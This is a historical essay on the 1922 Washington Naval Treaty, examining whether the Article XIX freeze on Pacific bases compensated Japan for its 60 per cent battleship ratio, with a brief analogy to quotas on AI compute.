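# The Pacific base freeze of 1922 as compensation for Japan's smaller battleship quota, and whether AI compute quotas could be offset the same way

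## What Japan gave up and what Article XIX froze

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Five-Power Treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It capped each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and allowed Japan 60 per cent of the tonnage it allowed the Americans and the British, a ratio of 5:5:3. Article XIX, the base freeze, kept fortifications and naval bases in much of the western Pacific as they stood on the day of signing. Japan had wanted 70 per cent, and historians often treat the freeze as compensation for accepting less. If they are right, a similar concession on another matter might help states agree to unequal shares of the computing power used for AI.

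### The conference and the ratio

The American government called the Washington Conference to stop a naval building race. According to Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during the war, and Britain then had to try to match them. Sir John Salmond, a judge who attended as New Zealand's delegate, reported to his parliament in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that America was building fifteen capital ships and that Japan was building or ready to build fourteen. Britain was preparing four battleships at about £10 million each. Salmond thought the treaty's main significance was financial. Nine governments sent delegations because the agenda also covered China and the Far East, but only the five naval powers negotiated over ships.

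Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presented a complete plan to the delegates on the opening day, 12 November 1921. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the Senate's print of that day's speeches, gives the terms. No power would build a new capital ship for at least ten years. The three largest navies would each abandon their building programmes and scrap some older ships. America offered to give up fifteen unfinished ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million. Hughes asked Japan to drop eight ships it had not yet laid down, scrap seven new ones at various stages of completion, including the battleship *Mutsu*, and scrap ten older vessels. The Spectator (1921) put the total for the three navies at 66 ships. It gave the ceilings for later replacement building as 500,000 tons each for Britain and America and 300,000 for Japan.

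Hughes proposed to base the ratio roughly on the navies' existing strength, measured by capital-ship tonnage. Salmond pointed out that this was a choice. A division by defensive need would have favoured Britain, and one by ability to pay would have favoured the United States. Existing strength looked more neutral than either, but the parties could not agree on what counted as existing strength. Hughes included construction already done on unfinished ships. According to Nakatani, the Japanese delegation at first put the real ratio of British, American and Japanese strength at 147:100:70.5. By that reckoning, Japan already had seven-tenths of American strength and was being asked to accept a smaller proportion.

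Seventy per cent was also what Japan's naval planners thought they needed. Nakatani explains that the navy expected to fight in the western Pacific, close to home, and calculated that it could win there with at least that share of its opponent's strength. American naval officers made much the same estimate, which is why they wanted Japan held to 60 per cent.

Japan did not get the 70 per cent it had demanded. Article IV of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, set ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ceilings for the three main powers had each risen by 5 per cent since November, so the ratio between them was unchanged. Seventy per cent of the American ceiling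 would have been 367,500 tons. Japan's ceiling was 52,500 tons below that, a difference of one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

Those ceilings governed replacement ships, and Salmond did not expect the fleets to settle at them until 1942, when Japan would have nine capital ships and the United States and Britain fifteen each. In the meantime, each power could keep a list of named ships. Japan's ten came to 301,320 tons, about 60 per cent of the initial American total but only 52 per cent of the British one. In bargaining over the lists, Japan saved the *Mutsu* and gave up the older *Settsu* instead, while the United States was allowed to finish two more ships and Britain to build two new ones.

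Japan's sacrifice had limits. Salmond put its losses at eighteen ships, built or building, of over 400,000 tons, against thirty ships and 845,740 tons for the United States. Hughes had also proposed to apply the 60 per cent rule to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the conference adopted it only for capital ships and aircraft carriers. Japan could have 81,000 tons of carriers to America's 135,000. The treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers, but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could build.

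### Article XIX, clause by clause

In the clearest contemporary account of the base freeze's purpose, Salmond explained that a navy with a fortified harbour far from home is, in effect, closer to its rival. The freeze stopped each of the three Pacific naval powers from reducing "the effective distance which separates that Power from the territories of the others". France and Italy were parties to the treaty but took on no obligation under Article XIX. A cable in the *Otago Daily Times* of 1 February 1922, archived in New Zealand's Papers Past as *Arms Conference*, reported that French and Dutch rights in their Pacific islands were unchanged.

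The first numbered clause covers all the islands that the United States held in the Pacific or might later acquire there, with two exceptions. One is for islands adjacent to the coasts of the United States, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. The other is for Hawaii, where the Americans already had a powerful base. The phrase "not including the Aleutian Islands" qualifies the Alaskan exception, so the Aleutians were frozen. The clause does not name Guam or the Philippines, but they fell under the general rule, and the cable in the *Otago Daily Times* singled them out as the American territories concerned.

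For the British Empire, the article freezes Hong Kong and all British islands, present or future, in the Pacific east of the meridian of 110° east. It exempts islands adjacent to the coast of Canada, the Commonwealth of Australia "and its Territories", and New Zealand. The exemption for New Zealand does not mention territories, so Salmond told his parliament that the freeze applied to the Cook Islands and Western Samoa. The meridian mattered more for Singapore, which the treaty does not name. Singapore lies at about 104° east, six degrees west of the line, so Britain kept the right to build a major naval base there.

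The Japanese clause lists the territories it covers instead of setting a general rule with exceptions. They are the Kurile Islands, the Bonin Islands, Amami-Oshima, the Loochoo Islands (now usually called the Ryukyus), Formosa (Taiwan) and the Pescadores. The freeze also covered any Pacific islands that Japan might acquire later. The main home islands are not on the list, so the freeze did not apply to them.

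| Power | Frozen as of 6 February 1922 | Left free by Article XIX |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Guam, the Philippines, the Aleutians and all other Pacific islands outside the exceptions, including later acquisitions | Hawaii; islands adjacent to the coasts of the United States, Alaska (except the Aleutians) and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; Pacific islands east of 110° E, including the Cook Islands, Western Samoa and later acquisitions | Singapore and everything else west of 110° E; Australia and its territories; New Zealand; islands adjacent to Canada |
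| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Ryukyus, Formosa and Pescadores; later acquisitions | The main home islands |

A closing paragraph defines what keeping the status quo meant. The three powers could not establish new fortifications or naval bases in the listed places, expand dockyards or other existing facilities for repairing and maintaining naval forces, or strengthen coast defences. Forts that stood on 6 February 1922 could remain, and the powers could repair and replace worn-out weapons and equipment as was customary in peacetime. According to the cable in the *Otago Daily Times*, the ban did not cover commercial harbour works, though a deeper channel or a longer quay can serve warships as well as freighters.

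Article XIX provides no way to check compliance. The treaty requires each power to tell the others which ships it is replacing, and to give the keel date, tonnage and principal dimensions of each new one, but it includes no duty to report on bases and no right to inspect them.

The freeze also barred Japan from strengthening Formosa and the Pescadores, which face the Philippines and the South China coast, or the Kuriles, which run north towards the Aleutians. A press cable of 24 January 1922, in Papers Past's *World Problems*, reported that the Japanese delegation had agreed to freeze the Bonins too, even though Japan regarded them as part of the homeland. Any estimate of what Japan gained must therefore subtract what it gave up under the same article.

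Article XIX does not mention the islands north of the equator that Japan had taken from Germany during the First World War, namely the Marianas (apart from American Guam), the Carolines and the Marshalls. Japan now governed them under a mandate, a form of trusteeship supervised by the League of Nations, and Article 4 of the mandate already prohibited military and naval bases and fortifications there. The United States had not joined the League and could not rely on that promise directly. Five days after the naval treaty, Hughes and the Japanese ambassador, Kijuro Shidehara, therefore signed a separate convention, *Treaty Between the United States and Japan* (1922). It gave the United States the benefit of Article 4 and provided that no later change to the mandate would affect American rights without American consent. Japan also agreed to send Washington a copy of its annual report to the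 League, so the mandated islands were subject to a reporting duty that Article XIX lacked. Their demilitarisation was not a new concession by Japan in February 1922, because the mandate already required it.

The baseline for the freeze was the day of signature, but the treaty came into force only on 17 August 1923, when all five governments had deposited their ratifications. That date appears on the title page of the British government's edition, H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936. A power that wanted to leave on that date had to give notice by the end of 1934, and without such notice the treaty would continue until two years after a power gave it. Notice from any one party ended the treaty for all of them. A power engaged in a war that affected its naval security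 could suspend nearly all its obligations, including Article XIX, so the freeze controlled the state of the bases on the day a war began.

### Was the freeze a payment?

A side-payment is something of value given on one matter so that a party accepts terms it would otherwise refuse on another. The freeze meets this definition only if Japan would have refused the 60 per cent ratio without it. It is not enough that Japan liked the freeze or that the freeze and the ratio appeared in the same document. If Japan would have signed anyway because it could not afford to go on building, the freeze was a welcome extra, and the treaty is a poor model for using side-payments to win consent.

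The treaty's wording does not settle whether the base freeze was compensation for Japan's smaller quota. Article IV does not mention bases and Article XIX does not mention tonnage. But the treaty's structure links them, because a single notice of termination would end both. Neither America nor Britain could therefore lawfully resume fortifying Guam or Hong Kong in peacetime and still hold Japan to its quota. The freeze also applied only to the three powers in the 5:5:3 ratio and left out France, which had Pacific islands of its own. Both features are consistent with an exchange, but equally with a precaution among the three navies most likely to fight one another in the Pacific. Salmond read the freeze as such a precaution, protecting all three while they cut their fleets.

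Later writers mostly favor the view that Japan received the freeze in exchange for the lower ratio. Nakatani calls Article XIX compensation for the ratio and credits it to Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation. According to minutes quoted by Pell in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department paper of 1936, Kato had asked for the freeze himself. But Nakatani also reports that Kato defended the treaty to his own officers by citing good relations with the United States and Japan's finances, and neither reason depends on bases. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says without qualification that Japan accepted the base pledge in return for its lower naval strength. A hostile essay of April 1922, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), dismissed the whole argument over a ratio of 6 or 7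 as "a cloud of dust thrown in the air to conceal the real objective". If this suspicion was right and the real objective was the bases, then Japan used the ratio to obtain the freeze, and it makes little sense to call the freeze compensation.

An AI agreement might cap total compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and give each state a quota. One can count compute in chips, in operations per second, or in total operations over some period. Like tonnage in 1921, a compute quota would be a proxy for what governments actually care about, which is what a rival could do with its allowance. Some state would have to accept a smaller quota, and it might do so in exchange for access to chips or data centres that others hold, or for a promise of protection. The 1922 precedent supports such a bargain only if the freeze secured Japan's consent to 60 per cent, and if something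 offered for a smaller compute quota could secure consent in the same way.

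## What the negotiating record shows

Tomosaburo Kato accepted Hughes's plan in principle soon after the opening session, but then contested the percentage. In mid-November he told the press that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 per cent in total tonnage, and that it might want nearly as much as the larger navies in purely defensive types of ship. Hughes responded by asking Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, to do his utmost to stop the Japanese government from insisting on a different ratio. The request appears in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a reply to Warren's telegram of 17 November.

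Hughes told Warren that 10:6 was "very liberal". He argued that the true proportion was nearer 10:5 if one counted the work already done on unfinished ships. The Japanese delegation left those ships out and arrived at 70.5 per cent. Sixty per cent was about ten points above Hughes's figure and ten below Japan's, so Hughes could see it as a concession to Japan and Kato could see it as a loss. Hughes also refused to discuss what Japan needed for its defence. He wrote that a higher ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back competitive building and amount to rejecting his whole proposal.

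Japan's case for 70 per cent rested on how many ships it needed, which depended partly on where an American fleet could refuel and repair. If Hughes would not raise Japan's ship quota, Japan could still improve its position by limiting American bases.

Japan evidently wanted a freeze on Pacific bases before anyone had asked it to accept 60 per cent. On 12 October 1921, a month before the conference opened, a Tokyo correspondent expected Japan to offer to suspend some of its own Pacific fortifications if the United States abandoned its bases at Guam, Hawaii and the Philippines (*Pacific Problems*, Waikato Times, 1921). In early November the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* argued that any such arrangement had to include Hawaii, because Pearl Harbor brought the American fleet 2,000 miles closer to Japan. Another cable, *Pacific Fortifications*, reported that observers took the article to reflect official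 views. Both reports concern a trade of bases for bases. Japan's interest meant that a freeze could help compensate it for a smaller quota, but Japan would probably have asked for one whatever ratio Hughes had proposed.

### Tokyo's instructions of 28 November

American officials read Japan's diplomatic telegrams throughout the conference. The Cipher Bureau, a New York office that Herbert Yardley ran for the State Department and the Army, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the delegates met. According to the U.S. Army, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Yardley printed some of them in his memoir, *The American Black Chamber* (1931), including Tokyo's 28 November instructions to Kato.

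Kato had put several possible positions to his government, which ranked them in its reply. It told him to avoid a clash with Britain and above all with the United States. If he could not get 70 per cent, he should try for 10:6.5. If he had to come down to 10:6, he should try to get a guarantee that the powers would reduce their Pacific defences, or at least leave them as they stood, to limit an opponent's ability to concentrate and manoeuvre its forces there. He should also enter a reservation making clear that Japan was agreeing to 10:6 for this purpose. The government wanted him to avoid a fourth position as far as possible.

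The instructions therefore tied 60 per cent to a guarantee on Pacific defences and gave a military reason. They are the best evidence that the freeze was compensation, because Japanese ministers wrote them for their own delegation, not for the Americans, a few days before Kato raised the matter with Hughes.

Tokyo's instructions to Kato do not prove that Japan would have refused 60 per cent without a freeze. Tokyo told him to try for the guarantee, but did not tell him to break off the talks if he failed. Yardley's text does not describe the fourth position, but Tokyo ranked it below 60 per cent with a guarantee, so it was presumably 60 per cent without one. Ministers disliked that outcome but did not forbid it. The treaty also lacks the reservation Japan wanted, a statement that it accepted the ratio because of the freeze.

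### The conversations of 1 and 2 December

Pell's memorandum of 1936 quotes the minutes of the decisive talks at length. American officials were then discussing a British proposal to renew Article XIX as a separate treaty, and Mr Dooman of the State Department read the passages aloud. Dooman opposed renewal and wanted to show that the freeze had been a concession to Japan, so he had a motive to choose extracts that supported this view, but the extracts came from notes made at the time of the talks.

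On 1 December Kato suggested privately to Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific islands. In his first response, the same day, Hughes said he thought the American people would probably refuse to give up the right to fortify their own possessions. He distinguished a naval base, which another power might regard as offensive, from fortification for defence alone. He then outlined a different plan, which he called a purely personal idea that he had not raised with his colleagues or the President.

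Under Hughes's plan, America and Japan could both still build fortifications in the Pacific, but a government that wanted to do so would have to notify the other, which could then terminate the whole naval agreement. If the American public insisted on fortifying Guam, for example, Japan could leave the treaty and build as many ships as it liked.

This plan incorporated Japan's central point, that a ratio tolerable with the existing bases might not be tolerable with new ones. But it gave Japan a poor remedy, because Japan would have had to resume a building race against a much richer country, and a battleship took years to complete. A navy that expected to fight near home would have gained more from a ban on the base than from permission to respond to it. The plan would have suited the United States better, because Congress would have remained free to act, with consequences only if Japan chose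 to leave. Article XIX as signed prohibits the work outright and includes no such right to leave.

Kato met Hughes and Balfour on 2 December and began with the ratio. He said that Japanese experts had worked out 10:10:7 some time earlier and that the government and parliament supported it. He saw no use in arguing the technical case again, though he still believed that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent. He also objected to losing the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes's plan treated as unfinished. She had steamed 500 miles under her own power, and the navy had commissioned her two days before. The Japanese public would resent scrapping her.

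If Japan conceded 60 per cent, he went on, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" If he could not satisfy them, the concession would rankle and damage the good feeling between the two countries that he hoped the conference would produce. He wanted suggestions and had two of his own. The proposed four-power agreement on the Pacific would help him greatly. An agreement to leave fortifications and naval bases as they stood would also help, because news of American works on the Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan.

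Kato then gave his terms. The United States would promise not to increase its fortifications or naval bases at Guam, in the Philippines or in Hawaii. Japan would promise not to fortify the islands he had named to Balfour. The minutes refer to four islands, but the list Dooman supplied names only three: Formosa, the Pescadores and Oshima. Kato added that he would have "considerable difficulty in accepting the 60 per cent" even if Hughes agreed to all this.

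The minutes give a different reason for the freeze from the one in Tokyo's instructions. Ministers at home wanted to restrict the movement of an enemy fleet, but Kato talked to Hughes about public feeling. He had an obvious reason to avoid the military argument, since a negotiator gains little by telling his counterpart that he wants to keep their navy at a distance. But he was also describing a real problem. He had told the British and Americans to expect strong naval and military opposition in Japan, and an admiral who gave up a figure that his own service regarded as essential needed to bring home something in return.

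His last remark deserves some scepticism. Tokyo had already authorised him to accept 60 per cent with a guarantee on bases, so he did not need further permission for such a bargain. By claiming that the freeze would still leave him in difficulty, he kept room to ask for more, and he next asked for the *Mutsu*.

Hughes replied that he could consider the Japanese proposal only as part of a comprehensive agreement that included the Four-Power Treaty and the American naval plan. He said the United States had already made important concessions in that plan and could not keep making more. If Japan accepted the whole agreement, the American delegation might consider a limit on fortifications, provided that all the parties to the Four-Power Treaty accepted the same limit. He later dropped that last demand, and France, which joined the Four-Power Treaty, accepted no obligation under Article XIX.

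By the end of the conversation, Hughes would consider a freeze only if Japan accepted 60 per cent, and a freeze made that figure easier for Kato to consider. Hughes had also added the political treaty to the exchange, which Kato had already said he wanted.

### Tokyo's consent and the *Mutsu*

The press knew the outline of this bargain almost at once. In *Washington Conference*, a cable of 2 December, a correspondent named limits on fortifications as one guarantee Japan wanted before it accepted the ratio. Another might be a three-power agreement to replace the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, a military pact between Britain and Japan dating from 1902. The correspondent explained that Japan felt isolated in the Far East without such an agreement. Kato denied that he was bargaining one question against another.

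On 5 December, Hughes recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) that he had told the French ambassador the naval experts had gone as far as they could. The experts had found no important difference in their figures but could not agree on whether to count ships under construction. The matter had therefore returned to Kato, Balfour and Hughes, who was waiting to hear the Japanese government's position. Hughes also hinted, in strict confidence, at something that would please France, and hoped to say more within 48 hours. He probably meant a place in the Pacific treaty, which had begun as an agreement among three powers.

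Hughes learned of Tokyo's attitude from Warren, his ambassador in Japan. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* answered a telegram that Hughes had sent on 3 December. Warren reported that he had discussed matters fully with Yasuya Uchida, the Japanese foreign minister, and that Uchida was keeping to a policy of "yielding on ratio as a part of the general agreement" on Pacific and Far Eastern questions. Warren added that this agreement included fortifications.

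Warren had also learned what Uchida told the Privy Council, the body that advised the emperor on treaties. Uchida explained that Japan would join Britain, the United States and France in an agreement on the Pacific because those three would necessarily stand together and Japan must not be isolated. The government had taken the ratio away from the naval experts and left the delegation to settle it as part of the larger question. Uchida did not mention 60 or 70 per cent. He said the government should decide on grounds broader than percentages, and he reported separately on fortifications and on China. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70 per cent, and did not discuss it. When some of them asked about the alliance with Britain, Uchida replied that Japan no longer needed it because Germany and Russia were no longer first-rank powers.

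The telegram shows how Japan's government gave up the 70 per cent ratio. Uchida presented the councillors with a general settlement that would keep Japan in the company of the other great powers, with the lower ratio as one part of it. He did not ask them to weigh the loss of ten percentage points of tonnage against the base freeze at Guam and Manila.

Kato, Hughes and Balfour still had to settle whether Japan could keep the *Mutsu*. Navy General Board, a naval enthusiasts' website and a weak authority, places their talks in Hughes's home from 12 December, with the British official Maurice Hankey taking the record. By its account they discussed the fighting value of ships as well as their tonnage, and used the battle of Jutland in 1916 to divide modern designs from older ones. Fighting value helps explain why one ship caused so much trouble. The *Mutsu* carried 16-inch guns, larger than those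 on any British battleship, and only one completed American ship matched her. If Japan kept both the *Mutsu* and her sister ship, the *Nagato*, it would have two ships of the most powerful type, while the United States and Britain would have one between them.

The settlement let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and restored the balance by letting the United States and Britain add ships. Under Article II of the treaty, the United States could complete two ships of the *West Virginia* class, and then had to scrap the older *North Dakota* and *Delaware*. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons, and had to dispose of four older ones when they were finished. After these exchanges, the United States would have three ships with 16-inch guns, and Japan and Britain would have two each.

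Hughes let Kato keep the ship that mattered to Japanese opinion, but he made no concession on the ratio, and the arrangement left Japan with a smaller fleet relative to the American one. When the Americans had finished their two new ships and scrapped the two old ones, their total would rise from 500,650 to 525,850 tons. Japan's retained fleet would then fall from about 60 per cent of the American total to about 57 per cent until replacement building began. The British total would fall slightly, because the four old ships Britain would scrap outweighed its two new ones.

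Britain, the United States, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty on 13 December. Two days later the three naval powers announced that they had agreed on the ratio, the *Mutsu* exchange and the status quo for Pacific bases. Kato had obtained his freeze, but the announcement exempted Hawaii, America's strongest position in the Pacific. He had asked for Hawaii to be included, and the *Asahi Shimbun* had called Pearl Harbor a substantial menace.

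### The dispute over "Japan proper"

The December announcement also exempted the islands composing "Japan proper" but did not list them. This became a problem in January, when the Japanese government argued that some of the smaller islands were part of Japan proper. The most important were the Bonins, roughly 600 miles south of Tokyo on the way to Guam.

The phrase "Japan proper" was also causing trouble in the Four-Power Treaty, where Japan wanted its main islands left out of the area the treaty covered. Hughes discussed the wording with Ambassador Shidehara on 14 January. He wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Shidehara* (1922) that he had thought the meaning was clear until Kato mentioned an opinion in Japan that it included the Bonins. Hughes wanted the phrase made absolutely definite, and Shidehara eventually suggested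 "the four main islands composing Japan proper".

That formula would have helped Japan's position in one treaty and hurt it in the other. If Japan proper meant only the four main islands, the freeze could cover the Bonins. Two days after the conversation, a cable from Tokyo reported that Japan's Diplomatic Council had approved a cabinet decision to insist on counting the Bonins and the Luchu (Ryukyu) Islands as part of the mainland under the freeze. Amami-Oshima lies at the northern end of the Ryukyu chain, so this claim would probably have exempted an island that Kato had offered on 1 December to leave unfortified.

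Japan had practical reasons to resist. On 21 January the *Chicago Tribune*'s Tokyo correspondent reported that big-gun emplacements on the Bonins were virtually complete (*Pacific Islands*, Taranaki Daily News, 1922). The plans also included a large aviation base and a wider channel for destroyers. The freeze would preserve whatever existed on the day of signing, so each week of delay let Japan complete more work that it could then keep.

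The governments ended the dispute by replacing the phrase with lists of names. Japan gave way on the Bonins in the last week of January, and a cable of 30 January in Papers Past reports Tokyo's general approval of the plan agreed by Hughes, Balfour and Kato. The naval treaty applied the freeze to all the disputed islands. Under a supplement signed the same day, the Four-Power Treaty covers only southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the mandated islands in Japan's case. Because the supplement omits the Bonins and Ryukyus, Japan could go on treating them as homeland under the Four-Power Treaty, even though the naval treaty took away its right to strengthen them.

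Japan made a substantial concession. Compared with Kato's terms of 2 December, it got a smaller freeze on the American side, because Hawaii was excluded, and accepted a longer list of its own islands. The additions included the Ryukyus, the Kuriles and perhaps the Bonins, depending on which island is missing from Dooman's list. On 2 March the Japanese consul-general in Sydney released an official cablegram, printed in The Press' *Pacific Fortifications* (1922), announcing that Japan was stopping its fortification work on the Bonins and Oshima at once and keeping its existing defences on Formosa and the Pescadores.

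The order of events also bears on whether the freeze was compensation for the lower ratio. Japan announced its acceptance of the ratio in December, more than six weeks before the parties settled which islands the freeze would cover. It could still have refused to sign in February, but it accepted a less favourable freeze without reopening the ratio. If the original freeze had been only just enough to bring Japan down from 70 per cent, weakening it should have caused a crisis.

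### Price, cover or package

The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* presents the freeze as a concession made in return for Japan's consent. Kato accepted the American ratio to break the deadlock and asked in return for limits on the forward bases that would help Britain and America project power into the western Pacific. Tokyo's instructions support this account, and so does Dooman's conclusion from the minutes that the United States had agreed to the freeze largely as a concession to Japan. The compensation fit the loss very closely, because Japan asked for the freeze while deciding whether to accept a smaller fleet, and the freeze would make that fleet more effective.

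It is hard to show that Japan's decision depended on the freeze. Kato may have accepted 60 per cent for other reasons, or seen that he would have to, and then looked for something to make it acceptable at home. His words on 2 December suggest this. He asked for arguments and suggestions, and mentioned the freeze second, after the four-power agreement. Tokyo had told him to avoid a clash with the United States above all. His later defence of the treaty to his own officers also suggests this, because it did not rely on the bases.

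A press report from the week of the settlement is weak evidence that Japan's decision was independent of the bases. On 14 December the Australian and New Zealand correspondent in Washington cabled that Japan's acceptance of the ratio had arrived the week before and was "unconditional", though accompanied by an earnest plea from Kato for the *Mutsu*. New Zealand newspapers carried the report as *Disarmament* and *The Naval Ratio*. The correspondent was contrasting the acceptance with the plea for one ship, so he probably meant that Japan had not made the *Mutsu* a condition. He did not say that Japan would have accepted 60 per cent without a freeze. Warren's telegram, from about the time the acceptance reached Washington, describes Japan as yielding within a general agreement that included fortifications. By the time the correspondent wrote, Hughes had already shown he was willing to consider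 the freeze and the four powers had signed their treaty, so Japan had less reason to attach conditions.

Political cover at home can still be a real condition of consent. If Kato could not have overcome naval opposition to 60 per cent without a concession to show for it, the freeze secured Japan's agreement, even though it affected politics in Tokyo more than war plans. Otherwise, it only spared him some trouble. The reactions in Tokyo are mixed evidence. The *Asahi Shimbun* attacked the delegates for not insisting on 70 per cent, so the freeze did not silence Kato's critics. But the Privy Council accepted the loss of the 70 per cent ratio without discussion, when it had heard only a progress report and the terms of the freeze were still unsettled.

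The documents fit best with the freeze being one part of a package. Hughes said on 2 December that he would consider it only on that basis, and Uchida described it to Warren the same way. On 9 December the Hokitika Guardian's *Washington Conference* (1921) reported that the proposals to Japan covered three subjects: the alliance and Pacific problems, the naval ratio, and bases and fortifications. The Four-Power Treaty may have mattered as much to Japan's civilian ministers as the freeze did. Uchida told the Privy Council that the reason for joining the other powers was the danger of isolation, and he listed bases separately in his report.

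The case for including China in the package is weaker. Uchida reported on Chinese matters at the same meeting, and Warren referred to a general understanding on the Far East. But the *Hokitika Guardian*'s correspondent noted that the powers were dealing with China separately. Hattori, a historian who has used Chinese diplomatic records, traces separate negotiations over Shandong, the Chinese province where Japan had taken over German rights, and over the Chinese Eastern Railway in Manchuria. China and Japan reached terms on Shandong two days before the naval treaty. The powers signed that treaty even though the railway talks had failed. The China settlement improved the atmosphere and may have made each side more willing to compromise, but nobody seems to have made the ratio depend on it, whereas Hughes did make the freeze depend on the ratio.

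A package is harder to use as a precedent than a single exchange, because it is unclear which concession was made in return for which. Japan gave up its alliance with Britain and its demand for seven-tenths of American naval strength. It gained a consultative treaty, a freeze on bases, the *Mutsu* and relief from an expensive arms race. Without the freeze, Japan might have asked for more elsewhere or signed with greater resentment. It seems less likely that Japan would have refused outright, because Tokyo feared a clash and isolation, but the Japanese navy was hostile enough to the 60 per cent ratio that refusal cannot be ruled out.

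The decrypted telegrams gave Hughes a good idea of what he could refuse. The NSA, America's signals-intelligence agency, credits Yardley's bureau with revealing that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were seeking, and says that the United States out-negotiated the Japanese as a result. This account is persuasive on the ratio. Because Hughes knew Tokyo's fallback positions, he did not need to offer 65 per cent or make any other concession on tonnage in return for Kato's signature, and he made none.

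The same telegrams were a less clear guide on bases. They showed that Japan would accept 60 per cent but wanted a guarantee in return. Since Tokyo had only told Kato to try for the guarantee, a bolder negotiator might have refused it and waited for him to fall back to the fourth position. That would have risked the whole conference on a guess about what that position was and whether Kato would use it. Hughes also did not need codebreaking to know that Japan linked the ratio to bases. Kato had described the exchange to him in person on 2 December, and Warren reported soon afterwards that Tokyo's concession on the ratio was tied to fortifications.

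Hughes granted the request but narrowed it. He excluded Hawaii, made Japan accept a freeze on its own islands, and kept Japan's quota at 60 per cent throughout. His concession does not prove that Japan would have refused to sign without it. According to the National Interest, he expected Congress to refuse the money for western Pacific bases in any case, so he had little reason to withhold the freeze even if it was unnecessary.

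## What the freeze was worth in ships

Japan wanted its quota raised by ten percent of American tonnage and got a freeze on Pacific bases instead. Naval officers in 1921 could roughly compare the two because they assumed that a fleet lost strength as it moved away from its base. By that reasoning, keeping the nearest American base far from Japan had much the same effect as removing ships from the American fleet. The size of the effect depends on how fast strength fell with distance, and on whether the United States would have built the bases that Article XIX prohibited.

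### Why a fleet needed a base near the fighting

A battle fleet could operate on its own only until its ships ran out of fuel, ammunition or food. Ellis (1992) explained in *Naval Bases* that it then had to return to a safe harbour where it could resupply and workers could dock, overhaul and refit the ships. The harbour needed its own guns and troops, because a fleet that had to guard its base was not free to look for the enemy. It also needed a steady flow of cargo ships from home, since even a rich country could not stockpile enough overseas in peacetime to last through a war. Ellis was a captain in the US Marine Corps, which reprinted his papers and dated them to 1921. But he probably wrote at least some of them before the First World War, because he treats Germany as a likely naval enemy in the Atlantic.

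A fleet could take supply and repair ships with it, but Ellis warned that they would burden it in battle, and that it would have to withdraw if it could not seize a harbour for them. A dry dock was especially hard to bring. Battleships needed one to repair damage below the waterline, where mines and torpedoes struck, and to remove the marine growth that slowed them down. According to a later article in Time, damaged ships that could not get back to their docks would be at the mercy of submarines and aircraft. After a battle off Japan, a damaged American battleship might have had to steam more than 3,000 miles to a dock, while a Japanese one would have had a dock close by.

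### Guam and Manila in 1922

Guam lies 3,300 miles from Hawaii, and Manila is another 1,523 miles to the west. The hostile essay of April 1922 reprinted by Teaching American History used these distances to explain why Guam mattered most. A fleet could steam from Hawaii to Guam without refuelling, but not to the Philippines. From Guam it could defend the Philippines and cut Japan's routes to the Marshall and Caroline islands. It would also be less than 1,400 miles from Japan's main naval bases.

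The United States had not built the base that this strategy required. According to William Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the navy never got enough money for a main base at Guam or in the Philippines, and could count on supplies only as far west as Pearl Harbor. Its planners expected both Guam and the Philippines to fall long before the main fleet could arrive. In the April 1922 essay's estimate, Guam and most of the Philippines would fall in about two weeks, and the Americans would then need about three years to regain a base in the Far East.

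Manila was better defended than Guam. Forts on the islands at the mouth of Manila Bay had 14-inch guns, and American officers hoped these would keep Japanese warships out, perhaps until the fleet arrived. But Manila had no dock for the fleet's largest ships, and planners later hoped to use floating docks instead. Time reported years afterwards that Manila still lacked adequate facilities to overhaul cruisers and battleships.

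In September 1922, Braisted reports, U.S. Navy planners estimated that supplying the fleet during its Pacific crossing would take 35 per cent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker.

Article XIX therefore took no working fleet base away from the United States. It stopped the Americans from building one.

### How much strength distance cost

American officers assumed that a force lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base. Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, lists the causes as poor maintenance, fouled hulls, lower morale and enemy attacks on the way. By his account, a fleet that crossed 3,000 miles to fight in the western Pacific would lose 30 per cent. This would reduce an American advantage of 10 to 7 to 7 to 7, and one of 10 to 6 to 7 to 6, a margin of about 17 per cent that American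 officers considered barely adequate.

The Japanese navy based its 70 per cent figure on the assumption that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be only 43 per cent stronger, but if Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 67 per cent stronger, well above the threshold. Japanese officers therefore thought that ten percentage points of tonnage could decide whether they won or lost.

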